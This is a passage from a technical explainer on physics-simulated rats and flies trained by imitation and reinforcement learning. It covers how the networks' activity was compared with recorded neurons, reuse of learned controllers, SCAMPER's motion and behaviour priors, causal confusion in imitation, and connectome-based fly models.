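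It generalised well to movement outside the training clips. The article shows the errors as graphs, but Zhang and colleagues, whose MIMIC-MJX framework rebuilds the same method, report a median tracking error of about 7 millimetres for their own rat. They note that this is under 5% of an adult rat's body length and consistent with the 2024 result. The error is the distance between the simulated body and the fitted skeleton, which has errors of its own, so the simulated body can be somewhat farther from the real rat.

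Errors in the 2024 study grew with time, mostly because the simulated body slowly drifted across the floor away from the real rat's position, even while its pose stayed about right. When the deviation became too large, the researchers reset the body to the real rat's pose and let it continue, so the simulated rat did not run for 607 hours on its own. They measured robustness by the time between resets, which was longest for decoders with memory. Those decoders also imitated more accurately, especially during slow movements. A longer preview generally made the controller more robust, but the longest one, 200 milliseconds, made the imitation less accurate.

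Only 71 minutes of well-chosen movement was enough to train a controller that could follow a rat through weeks of natural behaviour. But the controller needs a real rat's next body positions as input, which is why *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* calls it purely imitative. It does not decide what a rat should do next.

### How well the network predicts neurons

Once the simulated rat was repeating the real rat's movements, every moment of the recording had both the spikes from the rat's brain and the values of the network's units. Aldarondo and colleagues fitted encoding models to see what best predicted each neuron's spikes in 20-millisecond bins.

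Spikes come in whole numbers, and most bins hold few or none, so the researchers used a Poisson regression, which predicts an average count and assigns a probability to each possible count. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the real spikes are under the regression with how probable they are if the neuron always fires at its average rate. Suppose a neuron fires 0 spikes in one bin and 2 in the next. Predicting the average of 1 for both bins gives the observed pair a probability of about 0.068. A regression that predicts 0.5 and 1.5 gives it about 0.152, which is 2.25 times as high. The score for these two bins is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. The scores of all the bins add up, so a tiny advantage per bin can become a large total over a long recording.

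This score ranks two predictors but doesn't measure how close either comes to the neuron's noise ceiling. One can be clearly better even when both leave most of the firing unexplained.

The researchers first tried to predict neural activity from features of the rat's movement that could be measured or inferred. These were the joint angles and speeds, the positions and speeds of the tracked points, and the joint forces computed by the simulator. Pose was the best predictor among them. The researchers then tried the layers of the network, one at a time. In both brain areas, the network predicted activity significantly better than any of the movement features. The best predictor was the first layer of the decoder, where the network first combines the compressed plan with the current state of the body.

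The network outperformed the movement features even though those features came from the real rat and the network was controlling a simulated body that was always slightly out of place. There were more network layers to choose from than movement features, but luck in choosing among layers can't explain much of the difference, because a single layer gave the best results overall.

The researchers also shifted the predictors in time by up to a second. Most neurons in both areas led the movement. On average, joint angles from about 200 milliseconds later best predicted the neurons' activity, while the network's activity predicted it best with almost no shift.

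Representational similarity analysis gave the same ranking. The researchers calculated the distances between types of behaviour, such as walking, rearing, grooming and sniffing. They calculated each distance from two separate halves of the data, the odd and the even occurrences of each behaviour, so that random noise in one half could not make two behaviours look more different than they are. The pattern of distances in the brain was closer to the pattern in the network than to that in any movement feature.

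They repeated this with all the networks they had trained, which differed in design and settings. Networks that imitated better also resembled the brain more. Imitation performance, measured by reward or by time between resets, accounted for 44% to 63% of the variation in similarity across networks, or 18% to 39% when each animal was counted separately. One possible explanation is that learning to control a rat's body better makes a network's activity more like that of a rat's brain. Another is that a network that imitates badly spends its time in poses the real rat was not in, so its activity would match the rat's brain less well whatever it had learned.

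### Noise in the network and in the neurons

The encoder can vary the amount of random noise in each of its 60 numbers from moment to moment, and it learned to do so differently for different behaviours. The researchers could tell the behaviour from the pattern of noise alone.

Theories of motor control predict something like this. When a person reaches for a cup, the final position of the hand matters much more than the height of the elbow. A good controller corrects errors that affect the outcome and leaves other errors uncorrected, a strategy called the minimal intervention principle. To test whether the network was doing this, Aldarondo and colleagues kept the total amount of noise the same but either spread it evenly across the 60 numbers or moved it from the noisy numbers to the less noisy ones. Both changes made the imitation worse and failures more frequent.

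Networks that had to carry more noise imitated slightly worse, so the noise doesn't help by itself. If there has to be noise, it helps to put it where it does little harm. The network's pattern of noise across behaviours also resembled the pattern of variability in the real neurons. That comparison is looser than the others because nobody can measure how variable a neuron is at a single instant, so the study used the variation in each neuron's spike counts over a sliding one-second window.

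### The 2025 correction

In August 2025, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that reported a bug in the code that extracted spikes from the recordings. The code's last step made the spikes of some neurons disappear for short, regular periods. The quality filters then rejected those neurons as badly recorded, although the recordings themselves were fine.

| | Originally | After the fix |
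|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the dorsolateral striatum | 1,249 | 2,654 |
| Neurons in the motor cortex | 843 | 1,177 |
| Striatal neurons in the main prediction comparison | 732 | 1,788 |
| Cortical neurons in the main prediction comparison | 769 | 1,095 |

The number of striatal neurons more than doubled, and the number in motor cortex rose by about 40%. The team reran the analyses, updated the figures, and reports that every result held, with similar effect sizes. That is fairly reassuring because the added neurons were not in the original analysis, so they work as a partial replication. But they come from the same six rats, so the correction can't rule out that a finding depends on something peculiar to those animals or to where the electrodes were placed. With three rats per area, the number of animals limits the study more than the number of neurons does.

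### Heavier bodies and other kinds of network

Aldarondo and colleagues ran two kinds of control to find out whether the match really comes from inverse dynamics.

In one, they trained networks on simulated rats whose total mass ranged from half to twice the normal value, and on simulated rats of normal total mass whose heads were lighter or heavier relative to the rest of the body. The movements to copy stayed the same, so only the forces needed to produce them differed. If the match with the brain depends on the network having learned the physics of a rat's body, the match should get worse when the body is wrong.

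Many of the networks with altered bodies predicted individual neurons less well. The similarity analysis was less sensitive, and its scores declined only occasionally. The drop in prediction is the study's best evidence that physics matters, because no feature of the recorded movement can explain it. But the altered bodies frequently led to worse imitation as well, and a network that follows the rat less closely should predict its neurons less well, whether or not physics matters. Comparing the networks only at moments when they imitated equally well would separate the two explanations.

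The head experiment is also a better test for a learned model of the body than the experiment on total mass. If every part of a body becomes twice as heavy, gravity, inertia and friction with the floor all double, so nearly every torque doubles and the pattern of torques across the joints barely changes (apart from the effects of the joints' springiness and damping). A heavier head on a lighter body changes that pattern, so the effect of a learned model should be easier to see.

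The other control replaced the function that the network performs. Aldarondo and colleagues trained two alternatives on the data from their best imitator:

- A *forward model* receives the body's present state and a motor command, and predicts the state that will result. Many theories of motor control give the brain one of these, to anticipate the consequences of its own actions.
- A *forecasting model* receives up to five past states and predicts the next ones. It knows nothing about commands.

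Neither alternative model predicted neural activity better than the inverse dynamics model, and both were less similar to the brain. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the alternatives learned from examples while the inverse dynamics model learned by reinforcement, and because a real brain might combine several such models.

A bigger problem is that the models had different information. Only the inverse dynamics model received the rat's movement over the next 100 milliseconds. The forecasting model had to predict the future from the past, and the forward model received only the present state and one command. Because neural activity mostly precedes movement, a model given the upcoming movement has an advantage in predicting that activity, regardless of what the model computes. A fairer comparison would give the same future movement to a network that uses it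 for something other than producing torques, such as compressing and reconstructing it.

### Why torques can't be read off a movement

The forces behind a recorded movement can't be read directly from the recording, so a network is trained for days to find them. One reason is noise in the tracking, but even a perfect recording would leave Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem, because different muscle forces can produce the same movement.

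Take a rat's elbow with two muscles, and invented numbers. The flexor bends the elbow and pulls at a distance of 2 millimetres from the joint. The extensor straightens it and pulls at a distance of 1 millimetre. The torque on the joint is each force times its distance, so

net torque = 2 × flexor force − 1 × extensor force.

Suppose that the movement on video needs a net torque of 6 newton-millimetres. There are two unknown forces and only one equation, so there are endless solutions, including these:

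| Flexor (newtons) | Extensor (newtons) | Net torque | Effort (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 72 |

The elbow moves identically in all three cases, so they would look the same on any video. A penalty on effort favors the first row. A real rat might well use the third, even though it takes eight times the effort, because tensing both muscles stiffens the joint. That helps if something might bump into the arm, but the video doesn't show this benefit.

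The 2024 rat avoids this choice because it has no muscles, only motors that apply torque directly. Its output would be 6 for all three rows. This makes the problem easier, but it also means that nothing in the network corresponds to the difference between a relaxed rat and a tense one, a difference that has to come from the nervous system.

Movement does not always determine the torques either. A leg's movement and mass determine them while it swings through the air, but not when several feet are on the ground. For example, a rat can stand still and push its front paws outwards against the floor. Friction pushes back and the forces on the body cancel, so nothing moves even though the torques at the shoulders and elbows change.

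The effort penalty largely determines which of the possible solutions training finds. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) gives some evidence of how much it matters. In that study, a simulated mouse arm with muscles learned to copy recorded reaching. Adding naturalistic constraints on energy and velocity made the simulated muscle activity a better predictor of real muscle recordings. The movement to copy was the same, so the movement alone could not have determined the muscle activity.

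### From better prediction to what the brain computes

In their 2024 paper, Aldarondo and colleagues built and trained the network to perform inverse dynamics. Its activity predicts the activity of neurons in motor cortex and striatum better than features of movement do, and better than two networks with other functions. They infer that these areas probably take part in inverse dynamics, but they describe the finding only as "consistent with" that role and allow that such activity could also support other processes, such as motor learning. Almani and colleagues are also cautious, reporting in their review only that the network fit better than the alternatives, and Wang-Chen and Ramdya treat the result as a way to identify candidate brain regions.

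Aldarondo and colleagues raise the strongest objection themselves, which is that some combination of measurable features should, in principle, predict the neurons' activity just as well as the network does. The network is a function that turns the rat's coming movement and present state into torques, so everything in it derives from movement. It predicted the activity better than each movement feature did separately, in a regression that can only add features up. The network can combine them in more complicated ways, so it is no surprise that it does better.

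They reply that their model is causal because its activity moves a body, whereas a list of joint angles only describes the movement. They also say that the model focuses attention on what a brain area does, instead of listing the information that passes through it.

These replies are good reasons to build such models. Movement features can be combined in infinitely many ways, and a researcher who searched for the combination that best fits the neurons would learn little from finding it. Here the physics of the body determined the combination, and the neural data were used only in the final regression. It is a real finding that a combination chosen this way predicts neural activity better than pose does, because that prediction could have failed.

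But the replies don't establish that the brain areas compute torques. The network causes the movement in the simulator, which shows that a system like this can move a rat's body. It doesn't show whether the motor cortex moves the rat in the same way, because many different networks could move the body. For example, Aldarondo and colleagues used networks of several designs, and all gave broadly similar results.

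Suppose a brain area computes no forces and only compares a plan for where the body should be in the next fifth of a second with where the body is now. Its activity would still resemble the early layers of a network that receives those two things as input. The best match in the study was with the first layer of the decoder, well before the network outputs torques. That layer predicted brain activity better than the inputs did, so something about mixing them helps. But the article doesn't describe a test with an untrained network, which would mix the same inputs at random. If random mixing gave most of the improvement, the learned physics would explain little of it.

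The similarity of the results from two different areas also counts against the conclusion. The motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum sit at different levels of the motor system and presumably have somewhat different functions. Both may contribute to inverse dynamics, but the method might also give this result for any area whose activity precedes movement. Recordings from an area that should have nothing to do with torques would help to decide, but the study has none.

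Prediction from recordings is a weak tool for this kind of question in any case. Merel and colleagues could silence part of their simulated network and see the jump fail, but the 2024 study only recorded the rats' neurons. When the same laboratory did remove part of the brain, the result didn't fit a simple view of motor cortex. *Motor cortex is required for learning but not for executing a motor skill* (2015) describes rats that learned to press a lever twice with a set interval between presses, and kept the skill after losing their motor cortex. The ball-tapping task of the 2019 simulated rat is adapted from this experiment. Something else in the nervous system must have been producing the right forces. According to a later paper listed on the Ölveczky Lab's *Publications* page, the role of motor cortex in carrying out a sequence of movements depends on the demands of the task. So motor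 cortex might show activity that looks like inverse dynamics during a movement the rat could make without it.

A direct test would separate movement from force in a living animal. Researchers could strap a small weight to a rat's head, wait until it walks normally again, and record the same neurons with and without the weight. The neurons' activity should hardly change if they encode movement, but it should change if they help compute torques, and a simulated rat with an equally heavy head should predict how. Edward Evarts did an early version in the 1960s with monkeys that moved their wrists against different loads, and found that many motor cortex neurons followed the force more closely than the position. Aldarondo and colleagues have already simulated rats with heavier and lighter heads, but their real rats never carried a load.

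## Simulated flies and rats that reuse learned movement in new tasks

The controller of the 2024 rat works only while it has a recording to follow. Several groups have since tried to keep the skill of turning a target body position into motor commands, and to train a new network that chooses the target. The alternative is to train an agent from scratch on every task, but Almani and colleagues point out that behaviour learned by exploration alone may look unnatural. With reuse, researchers would collect the animal recordings once and get natural movement in many tasks.

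### A fruit fly that walks and flies

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built an agent of this kind with the body of a female fruit fly. They took flies apart, dissolved the soft tissue, bleached the shells and imaged the pieces under a microscope. The model has 67 rigid segments, 66 joints and 102 degrees of freedom. To get the masses of the body parts, they weighed 52 flies in two batches, then weighed each batch again after removing the wings, legs, heads and thoraxes in turn. A whole fly weighed just under a milligram. The model's feet can grip, because real flies walk on walls and ceilings.

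Air is harder to simulate than the body, because computing the true flow around a wing that beats about 200 times a second would take far too long. The researchers instead used a formula that estimates the force on each wing from its shape and current speed. The formula ignores wing bending and the swirls of air left by earlier strokes. To make up for this, they replayed a real hovering fly's wing movements on the model and adjusted the formula's coefficients until the lift roughly balanced the fly's weight. The model's ability to hover is therefore weak evidence that its aerodynamics are right. The tuning doesn't have to be exact, though, since the model still flew well after they changed the two most important coefficients by as much as 20% and retrained the controller.

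For walking, the researchers started with nine overhead videos of groups of ten flies in a shallow dish. They kept the moments when a female was more than a body length from any other fly, which gave about 16,000 snippets averaging 0.3 seconds and totaling 80 minutes. They used about 13,000 of these (64 minutes) for training. An overhead camera can't record height, so the model imitates heights that the researchers filled in with reasonable guesses. They held the body at one fixed height and gave each swinging foot a smooth arc, with sizes estimated from a separate side-view video.

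The flight data are much scarcer. High-speed cameras recorded 44 spontaneous turns and 92 escapes from a looming shape, and the researchers doubled these 136 trajectories by adding a mirror image of each. The doubled set lasts about 53 seconds, so real flies performed less than half a minute of it. Training used 43 of the 53 seconds. The recorded flies were *Drosophila hydei*, a larger species than the modelled *Drosophila melanogaster*. *D. hydei* beats its wings about 192 times a second, compared with 218 for *D. melanogaster*. Vaxenburg and colleagues call these the best free-flight data available.

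Each controller receives signals from the body's own senses and a steering command, which is the change in position and orientation that the body should make next. This command is much simpler than the rat's preview of every joint, and it makes the fly controllers easy to reuse because a new network only has to specify where the body should go, not what the legs should do. The walking controller outputs 59 commands and took about a billion simulation steps of reinforcement learning to train, while the flight controller outputs 12 and took about 100 million.

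Flight took less training partly because the controller started with a built-in wing-beat. A fixed pattern generator repeats the wing-beat of a hovering fly, and the network only adds small corrections and adjusts the frequency. The researchers chose this design because real flies also seem to steer through small departures from a standard wing-beat.

On 56 flights not used in training, the model's median position error was 0.25 millimetres, under a tenth of its body length, and its median orientation error was under 5 degrees. When walking, the model kept at least three feet on the ground, with more down at slow speeds, and turned by taking shorter steps on the inside of the curve, as real flies do. The article gives the median position error for walking as 0.4 *centimetres*, which is longer than the fly. This seems inconsistent with the accurate tracking it describes, so it may be a misprint.

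The flight reward covered the body's path but not the wing angles, so comparing the model's wing strokes with those of real flies tested the model. The strokes were similar, including the small differences between left and right that produce a sharp turn. But the design built in much of this resemblance, since the pattern generator came from a real fly and training penalised departures from it. The model didn't match real flies in wing-beat frequency, which its designers had confined to a band about 22 beats a second wide. Real flies changed their frequency by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the model changed it by about 10 at most.

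The model's grip is a better example of something it learned without being shown. Nobody had measured how flies use their sticky feet from moment to moment, so the walking reward did not include adhesion, but the model still learned to grip with the feet that were on the ground.

Vaxenburg and colleagues also warn against interpreting the controller's commands biologically. Most of the joints have position actuators, so the network outputs a target angle and the simulated motor applies force to move the joint towards it. This speeds up training, but muscles don't work this way. The researchers recommend interpreting only the resulting torques. Anyone repeating the 2024 rat study with fly neurons would have to account for this difference, because the network's output layer computes target angles, which a fly's motor neurons don't.

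### Steering the flight controller by sight

To reuse the flight controller, the researchers kept it fixed and trained a second network, the navigator, to send it steering commands. The navigator receives images from two simulated eyes, each 32 by 32 pixels, roughly the resolution of a real fly's eye. It also receives sensory signals from the body and a target height and speed. The flight controller gets no visual input.

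They tested the pair on two kinds of terrain. In one, the fly had to stay at a constant height above random bumps. In the other, it had to follow a winding trench without touching the walls, and a collision ended the attempt. The reward was based on speed and height, and neither task used recordings of flies flying over bumps or through trenches. The median height error was 0.45 millimetres over the bumps and 0.32 millimetres in the trench, where the trained fly reliably reached the end.

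Forty-three seconds of flight data, half of it mirrored, was enough to support flying that no fly in the data had done. It is harder to tell how much the recordings contributed, because the main article gives no scores for a simulated fly that had to learn wing control and navigation together, and the hand-built pattern generator might account for a good part of the success.

Vaxenburg and colleagues released their controllers, so others can build on them. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses successful simulator runs of the walking and flight controllers as training examples for a network with a fly's wiring.

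### One pipeline for five bodies

The software behind the 2024 simulated rat was only partly public and needed a large computing cluster. Zhang and colleagues built MIMIC-MJX, an open replacement that runs on a single graphics processor. They applied it to five bodies and measured how many simulation steps each needed to reach 95% of its best score.

| Body | Actuators | Movement copied | Steps needed |
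|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse forelimb | 9 muscles | Reaching for water | 10 million |
| Fruit fly | 61 motors | Walking on a ball | 120 million |
| Stick insect | 41 motors | Walking on a treadmill | 130 million |
| Worm | 95 muscles | Crawling forwards and backwards | 520 million |
| Rat | 38 motors | Walking, rearing and grooming | 650 million |

The number of actuators doesn't predict very well how much computation a simulated animal needs. The rat has fewer actuators than the fly but copies a much wider range of behaviour. The worm mostly wriggles, but it has to coordinate 95 muscles.

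The fly reached that 95% mark in 40 minutes, compared with 297 minutes using Vaxenburg and colleagues' software. Part of the gain comes from a different learning algorithm rather than faster simulation. The framework also needs little data. When Zhang and colleagues trained simulated rats on increasing numbers of five-second clips, they got most of the benefit from the first 50, or about four minutes of movement.

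The rat's median errors, about 5 millimetres in fitting the skeleton and 7 in imitating it, are for single frames, but a reusable controller also has to run for long periods without failing. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on 22 three-hour sessions from seven rats, ending an episode whenever the body strayed too far from the recording. About 83% of episodes lasted more than two minutes, although the training clips were only five seconds long. That is a big improvement on the 2024 controller, but still far from running all day. If failures continued at the same rate, half the episodes would end within about seven and a half minutes.

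They also made the rat's head heavier or lighter, as Aldarondo and colleagues did, and found that the imitation hardly got worse. Controllers like these would allow a cleaner comparison with real neurons, because worse imitation could no longer explain why a controller predicted neural activity less well.

### What the rat gains and loses from reuse

Like the 2024 network, the MIMIC-MJX controller has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder compresses the rat's upcoming movement into 16 numbers instead of 60. Zhang and colleagues call these numbers a motor intention. To reuse the controller for a new task, they discard the encoder, freeze the decoder, and use the task's reward to train a new network that outputs the 16 numbers.

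They compared this with a simulated rat that learned the same tasks from scratch, one of the few direct tests of the same agent with and without animal data. One task was to run at a set speed on flat ground. The other, adapted from the 2019 virtual rodent, was to climb out of a bumpy bowl.

In the bowl, the rat trained from scratch failed completely, and the rat with the frozen decoder got out. Zhang and colleagues then made the problem easier by replacing the torque motors with position actuators. Both rats now escaped, but 97.4% of the poses of the rat with the decoder fell within the range of poses in the recordings, against 0.7% for the rat trained from scratch.

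On flat ground, by contrast, the simulated rat trained from scratch reached every target speed from 0.1 to 2 metres a second, though its gait was jittery and unnatural. The rat with the decoder placed its feet much like a real rat but couldn't go faster than about 0.6 metres a second, roughly two standard deviations above the average speed in the recordings. Real rats can run much faster, but the recorded rats lived in an arena a metre across, where they had no room to run, so the decoder learned only the slower movement possible there.

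The comparison isn't entirely fair to the rat trained from scratch, because the other rat's decoder had already trained on imitation for hundreds of millions of steps. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately kept the rewards simple, whereas an engineer would normally add terms for smooth movement. The experiment still shows that imitation can replace much of that hand-tuning, and that it limits what the agent can do.

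The limit on the reused decoder's performance is partly adjustable. During imitation, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the decoder's input about the body's state, which makes the decoder depend more on the motor intention. When the decoder was reused, more noise made the simulated rat run faster but with a less natural gait.

### SCAMPER and its two priors

A new network that reuses a decoder still has to discover the task. At the start of training it outputs more or less random intentions, which make a rat twitch on the spot. It can still learn if every step towards the goal earns some reward. In most laboratory tasks, however, an animal is rewarded only after it has done the whole thing, so an agent that stays on the spot gets no reward to learn from.

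*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* introduces a system for this problem, called SCAMPER (Simulated Control via Augmented Motor Priors for Embodied Reinforcement learning). It uses the same rat body and the same 842 clips, and its training has four stages:

1. An expert network learns by reinforcement learning to imitate the clips.
2. A student controller, with its own encoder and decoder, learns to give the same commands as the expert. At the same time, a third network called the motion prior learns to predict the encoder's 16 numbers from the state of the body alone, without seeing where the real rat went next.
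3. With everything else frozen, another network, the behaviour prior, learns to make the same prediction.
4. A new network learns a task. At each moment it can either add a correction to the motion prior's prediction or let a random sample from the behaviour prior move the rat.

The motion prior and the behaviour prior are both trained to match the encoder, but at different stages. In stage 2 the encoder and the motion prior learn together, under a penalty for disagreeing. The penalty pulls the prior towards the encoder, but it also pushes the encoder to use less information about the goal, which harms imitation. The researchers therefore had to keep the penalty weak, and the motion prior never matched the encoder closely. It mostly predicts that the rat will carry on with what it is doing. In stage 3 the encoder no longer changes, so the behaviour prior can match it as closely as possible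 without harming imitation, and it learns the range of things that real rats went on to do from a similar posture.

The gap from the encoder was 5.88 nats for the behaviour prior and 14.35 for the motion prior. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a gap of zero would mean a perfect match. The difference of 8.47 nats means that the encoder's numbers for what the rat really did were, on a logarithmic average, about 4,800 times as probable under the behaviour prior as under the motion prior. Spread over the encoder's 16 numbers, that is a factor of about 1.7 for each. Neither prior could have reached zero, because a posture doesn't determine what comes next.

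The researchers tested each prior on its own by starting the simulated rat in 842 recorded poses and letting random samples from the prior drive it for five seconds each time. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns. Ten identical movements score 1, and ten completely different ones score 10. The behaviour prior scored higher at every level of sampling noise. Its movements were about as varied as the recordings with a little noise, and more varied with more noise.

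Convulsions would also make a rat's movements diverse, so realism matters as much as diversity. The behaviour prior's movements were also statistically closer to the recorded ones than the motion prior's were at every noise level. With moderate noise, the gap between its distribution of body heights and the recorded one was less than half as large as the motion prior's. At the highest noise level, the two gaps were almost equal (0.0162 and 0.0173), so some of the extra variety there probably isn't rat-like.

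The motion prior is better for steering. When the researchers trained the rat to run at different speeds by correcting the motion prior, it walked, trotted and galloped, although the recordings contain no trotting or galloping. When they corrected the behaviour prior instead, it never galloped. They then compared 18 features of the gait with data from real rats, in units of the real rats' own variation from stride to stride:

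| Gait | SCAMPER | MIMIC-MJX | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.59 | 1.28 | 3.44 |
| Trot | 1.19 | 2.72 | 11.01 |
| Gallop | 1.91 | 2.74 | 5.91 |

SCAMPER comes closest to a real rat in every test, and its walk is very good. Its gallop is less convincing, differing from a real one by almost two standard deviations on average. The left front paw is on the ground for 18% of each stride, compared with 40% in a real rat. The speed ceiling is gone, which suggests that it came partly from how Zhang and colleagues reused the decoder, not only from the recordings. The simulated rat trained from scratch had position actuators in these tests, because torque motors are so hard to learn with, but it still moved badly.

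The foraging task tests the whole system. The rat starts in the middle of an arena 2 metres in radius with ten treats in it, and earns a reward only when its head touches one. Each treat has a smell, but the formula makes it less than a trillionth as strong 1.5 metres away as at the source. The rat therefore has nothing to follow at the start and has to wander until it gets close to a treat.

When the treats were near the middle, every version of the rat found some. When the researchers moved them further out, only the full SCAMPER rat could do the task. The failure of the version with only the motion prior is the most informative, because that version was otherwise identical to the full system. It moved well but didn't explore enough to find out what the task was. During training, the full system relied on the behaviour prior at first, then mostly on the motion prior once it had learned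 to follow the smell.

The learned switch between priors isn't essential. With a fixed schedule that handed control to the motion prior within the first 30% of training, the rat collected 9.94 treats out of 10. With two schedules that switched later, it collected none. A constant blend of the priors worked when the motion prior had a quarter of the weight (9.91 treats) but failed completely when it had half. The advantage of the learned switch is that nobody has to search for a setting that works.

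The first three stages take more computation than the tasks themselves. They require 6 billion simulation steps, or about 56 hours on one graphics processor, before the rat learns any task, but they only have to happen once.

### Copying a movement without its cause

A real rat may cross the arena towards a Cheerio because it is hungry, has smelled the food, or remembers where the food was yesterday. The cameras record only its movement, so a controller trained on the recording learns how to cross an arena but not why the rat crossed it.

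Two thirds of the original flight trajectories in the fly data are escapes from a looming shape, which a fly takes as a sign that something is about to hit it. The training data include the path of each swerve but not the shape that provoked it. The flight controller can therefore perform an escape on command, but a simulated predator wouldn't trigger one. Someone would have to design a reward and use it to train the navigator network to recognise the threat and send the command.

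When researchers take the recorded trajectory away, something else has to choose what the agent does, and in each of these systems it comes from people. The fly gets a reward for height and speed, and the reused rat gets one for leaving a bowl. SCAMPER's behaviour prior is a little closer to the animal because it samples from what real rats tended to do next, but it has no hunger and receives no input from the outside world. The developers also describe their rat as effectively blind and deaf. They wrote the formula for how it smells treats, and no rat data went into how it responds.

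They tested how far a rat's posture determines its next movement. They took a moment from the simulated rat's imitation of the recordings, kept its body state fixed, and swapped in the short target movements that followed 32 similar postures. The choice of target accounted for 49.7% of the variation in the encoder's 16 numbers. So even over a fraction of a second, the state of the body doesn't determine what the animal will do. That depends partly on what is happening in its brain and partly on its surroundings, which the pose data don't include.

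Adding more information to the recordings can make imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed this for behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed at that moment. In the paper's example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard along with the rest of the scene can learn to brake whenever the light is on.

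Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and a dashboard light follows the brake pedal with a one-frame lag. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors. It is right 98% of the time and would do just as well on new recordings of the same driver. But a car driven by this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better.

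This is causal confusion, in which the imitator treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. De Haan and colleagues produced it deliberately in simple control problems and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this addition predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data than the network without it, but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the driver better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing on held-out recordings can't detect the problem, because the misleading clue is just as reliable there.

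The rat and fly controllers are fairly safe from this problem. Behavioural cloning needs the expert's actions, and nobody has recorded an animal's motor commands, so the controllers learn by reinforcement learning instead, with a body that falls over if they rely on the wrong clue. Some risk remains because the MIMIC-MJX decoder receives its own previous command as an input, which is the same clue that de Haan and colleagues planted. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version the copycat problem. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the decoder's body senses to stop it from relying on how those signals predict their own later values, and this also works against the copycat problem. SCAMPER's second stage does copy commands, but from an expert network rather than a rat. The student drives the body while the expert supplies the right command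 for every state the student reaches, so a bad habit shows up during training.

The danger is greater when a model learns an animal's decisions from recordings. Suppose rats usually lift their noses just before they rear up to reach a Cheerio. A model trained on poses would learn that a raised nose leads to rearing, and it would predict real rats very well. But if it controlled a simulated rat, it would make the rat rear whenever its nose went up, whether or not there was a Cheerio.

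De Haan and colleagues address this problem by experiment. They train one network on randomly chosen subsets of its inputs, so that it represents many hypotheses about which inputs the expert responds to (ten inputs allow 1,024). Then they either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses disagree most, or let the network act on different hypotheses and see which earns the most reward. Experimenters can't ask a rat what it would have done, but they can move the food, mask its smell or feed the rat beforehand, and record what changes. This would separate the effects of hunger and smell, which more hours of the same video could not do.

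Another partial remedy is to record more about what the demonstrator was attending to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to train imitators that are less easily misled. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent problem, and notes that some researchers attribute it to a change in the situations the imitator meets once it is in control. Whichever description is right, each known case has needed its own fix or laborious questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

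## Fly wiring diagrams as controllers, and the worm network that made a fly body walk

The rat and fly controllers described so far copied how an animal moves, but engineers designed the networks inside them. A connectome lets engineers copy the structure of the nervous system as well. A fly's wiring evolved over a long time to steer six legs and two wings, so a network that starts with that wiring might learn faster or behave more like a fly. In 2026 one group reported that a fly's wiring controls a simulated fly better than other wiring does. Another group made a fly body walk using a worm's wiring.

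### What the wiring leaves open

A connectome records neurons and their synapses. It can also include software predictions, made from the microscope images, of which transmitter (chemical messenger) each neuron releases. Modellers use these predictions to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets. A connectome lacks synaptic strengths, the neurons' own properties and most electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one neuron into the next.

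A single gap of this kind can stop a behaviour from working. A spike in the giant fibre, a neuron, triggers a fly's emergency take-off. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated a female fly's whole nervous system and found that the giant fibre could not make the jump muscle's motor neuron fire. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between them, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In a real fly, electrical synapses carry the signal too. The pathway worked when they added a connection by hand to stand in for the electrical synapses.

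A controller also needs links from the body's sensors to the sensory neurons and from the motor neurons to the muscles, and a map of the brain alone contains neither. Modellers often fill these gaps by training, but the trained parts can compensate for mistakes in the rest of the model, so good performance no longer shows that the rest is right.

### A visual network that predicted real neurons

The best evidence that wiring is informative comes from vision. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. Giving every connection its own adjustable strength would have left more than a million unknowns. The researchers reduced them to 734 by assuming that neurons of the same type share one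 reaction time and one resting voltage, and that each pair of connected types has one strength per synapse. A connection with ten synapses is therefore twice as strong as one with five between the same two types.

They set these 734 values by training the network to estimate how things move in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. A small trained decoder read the answer from the network's activity, but it received only one instant of activity at a time. Motion can't be detected from a single instant, so the network had to detect it.

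The team trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with 26 published studies of real flies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the first neurons in the fly's visual pathway to respond to a particular direction of motion.

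Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network predicted the brightness preferences correctly but the direction preferences badly. Networks trained on the task but given only the average connections between cell types, not the connections between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly.

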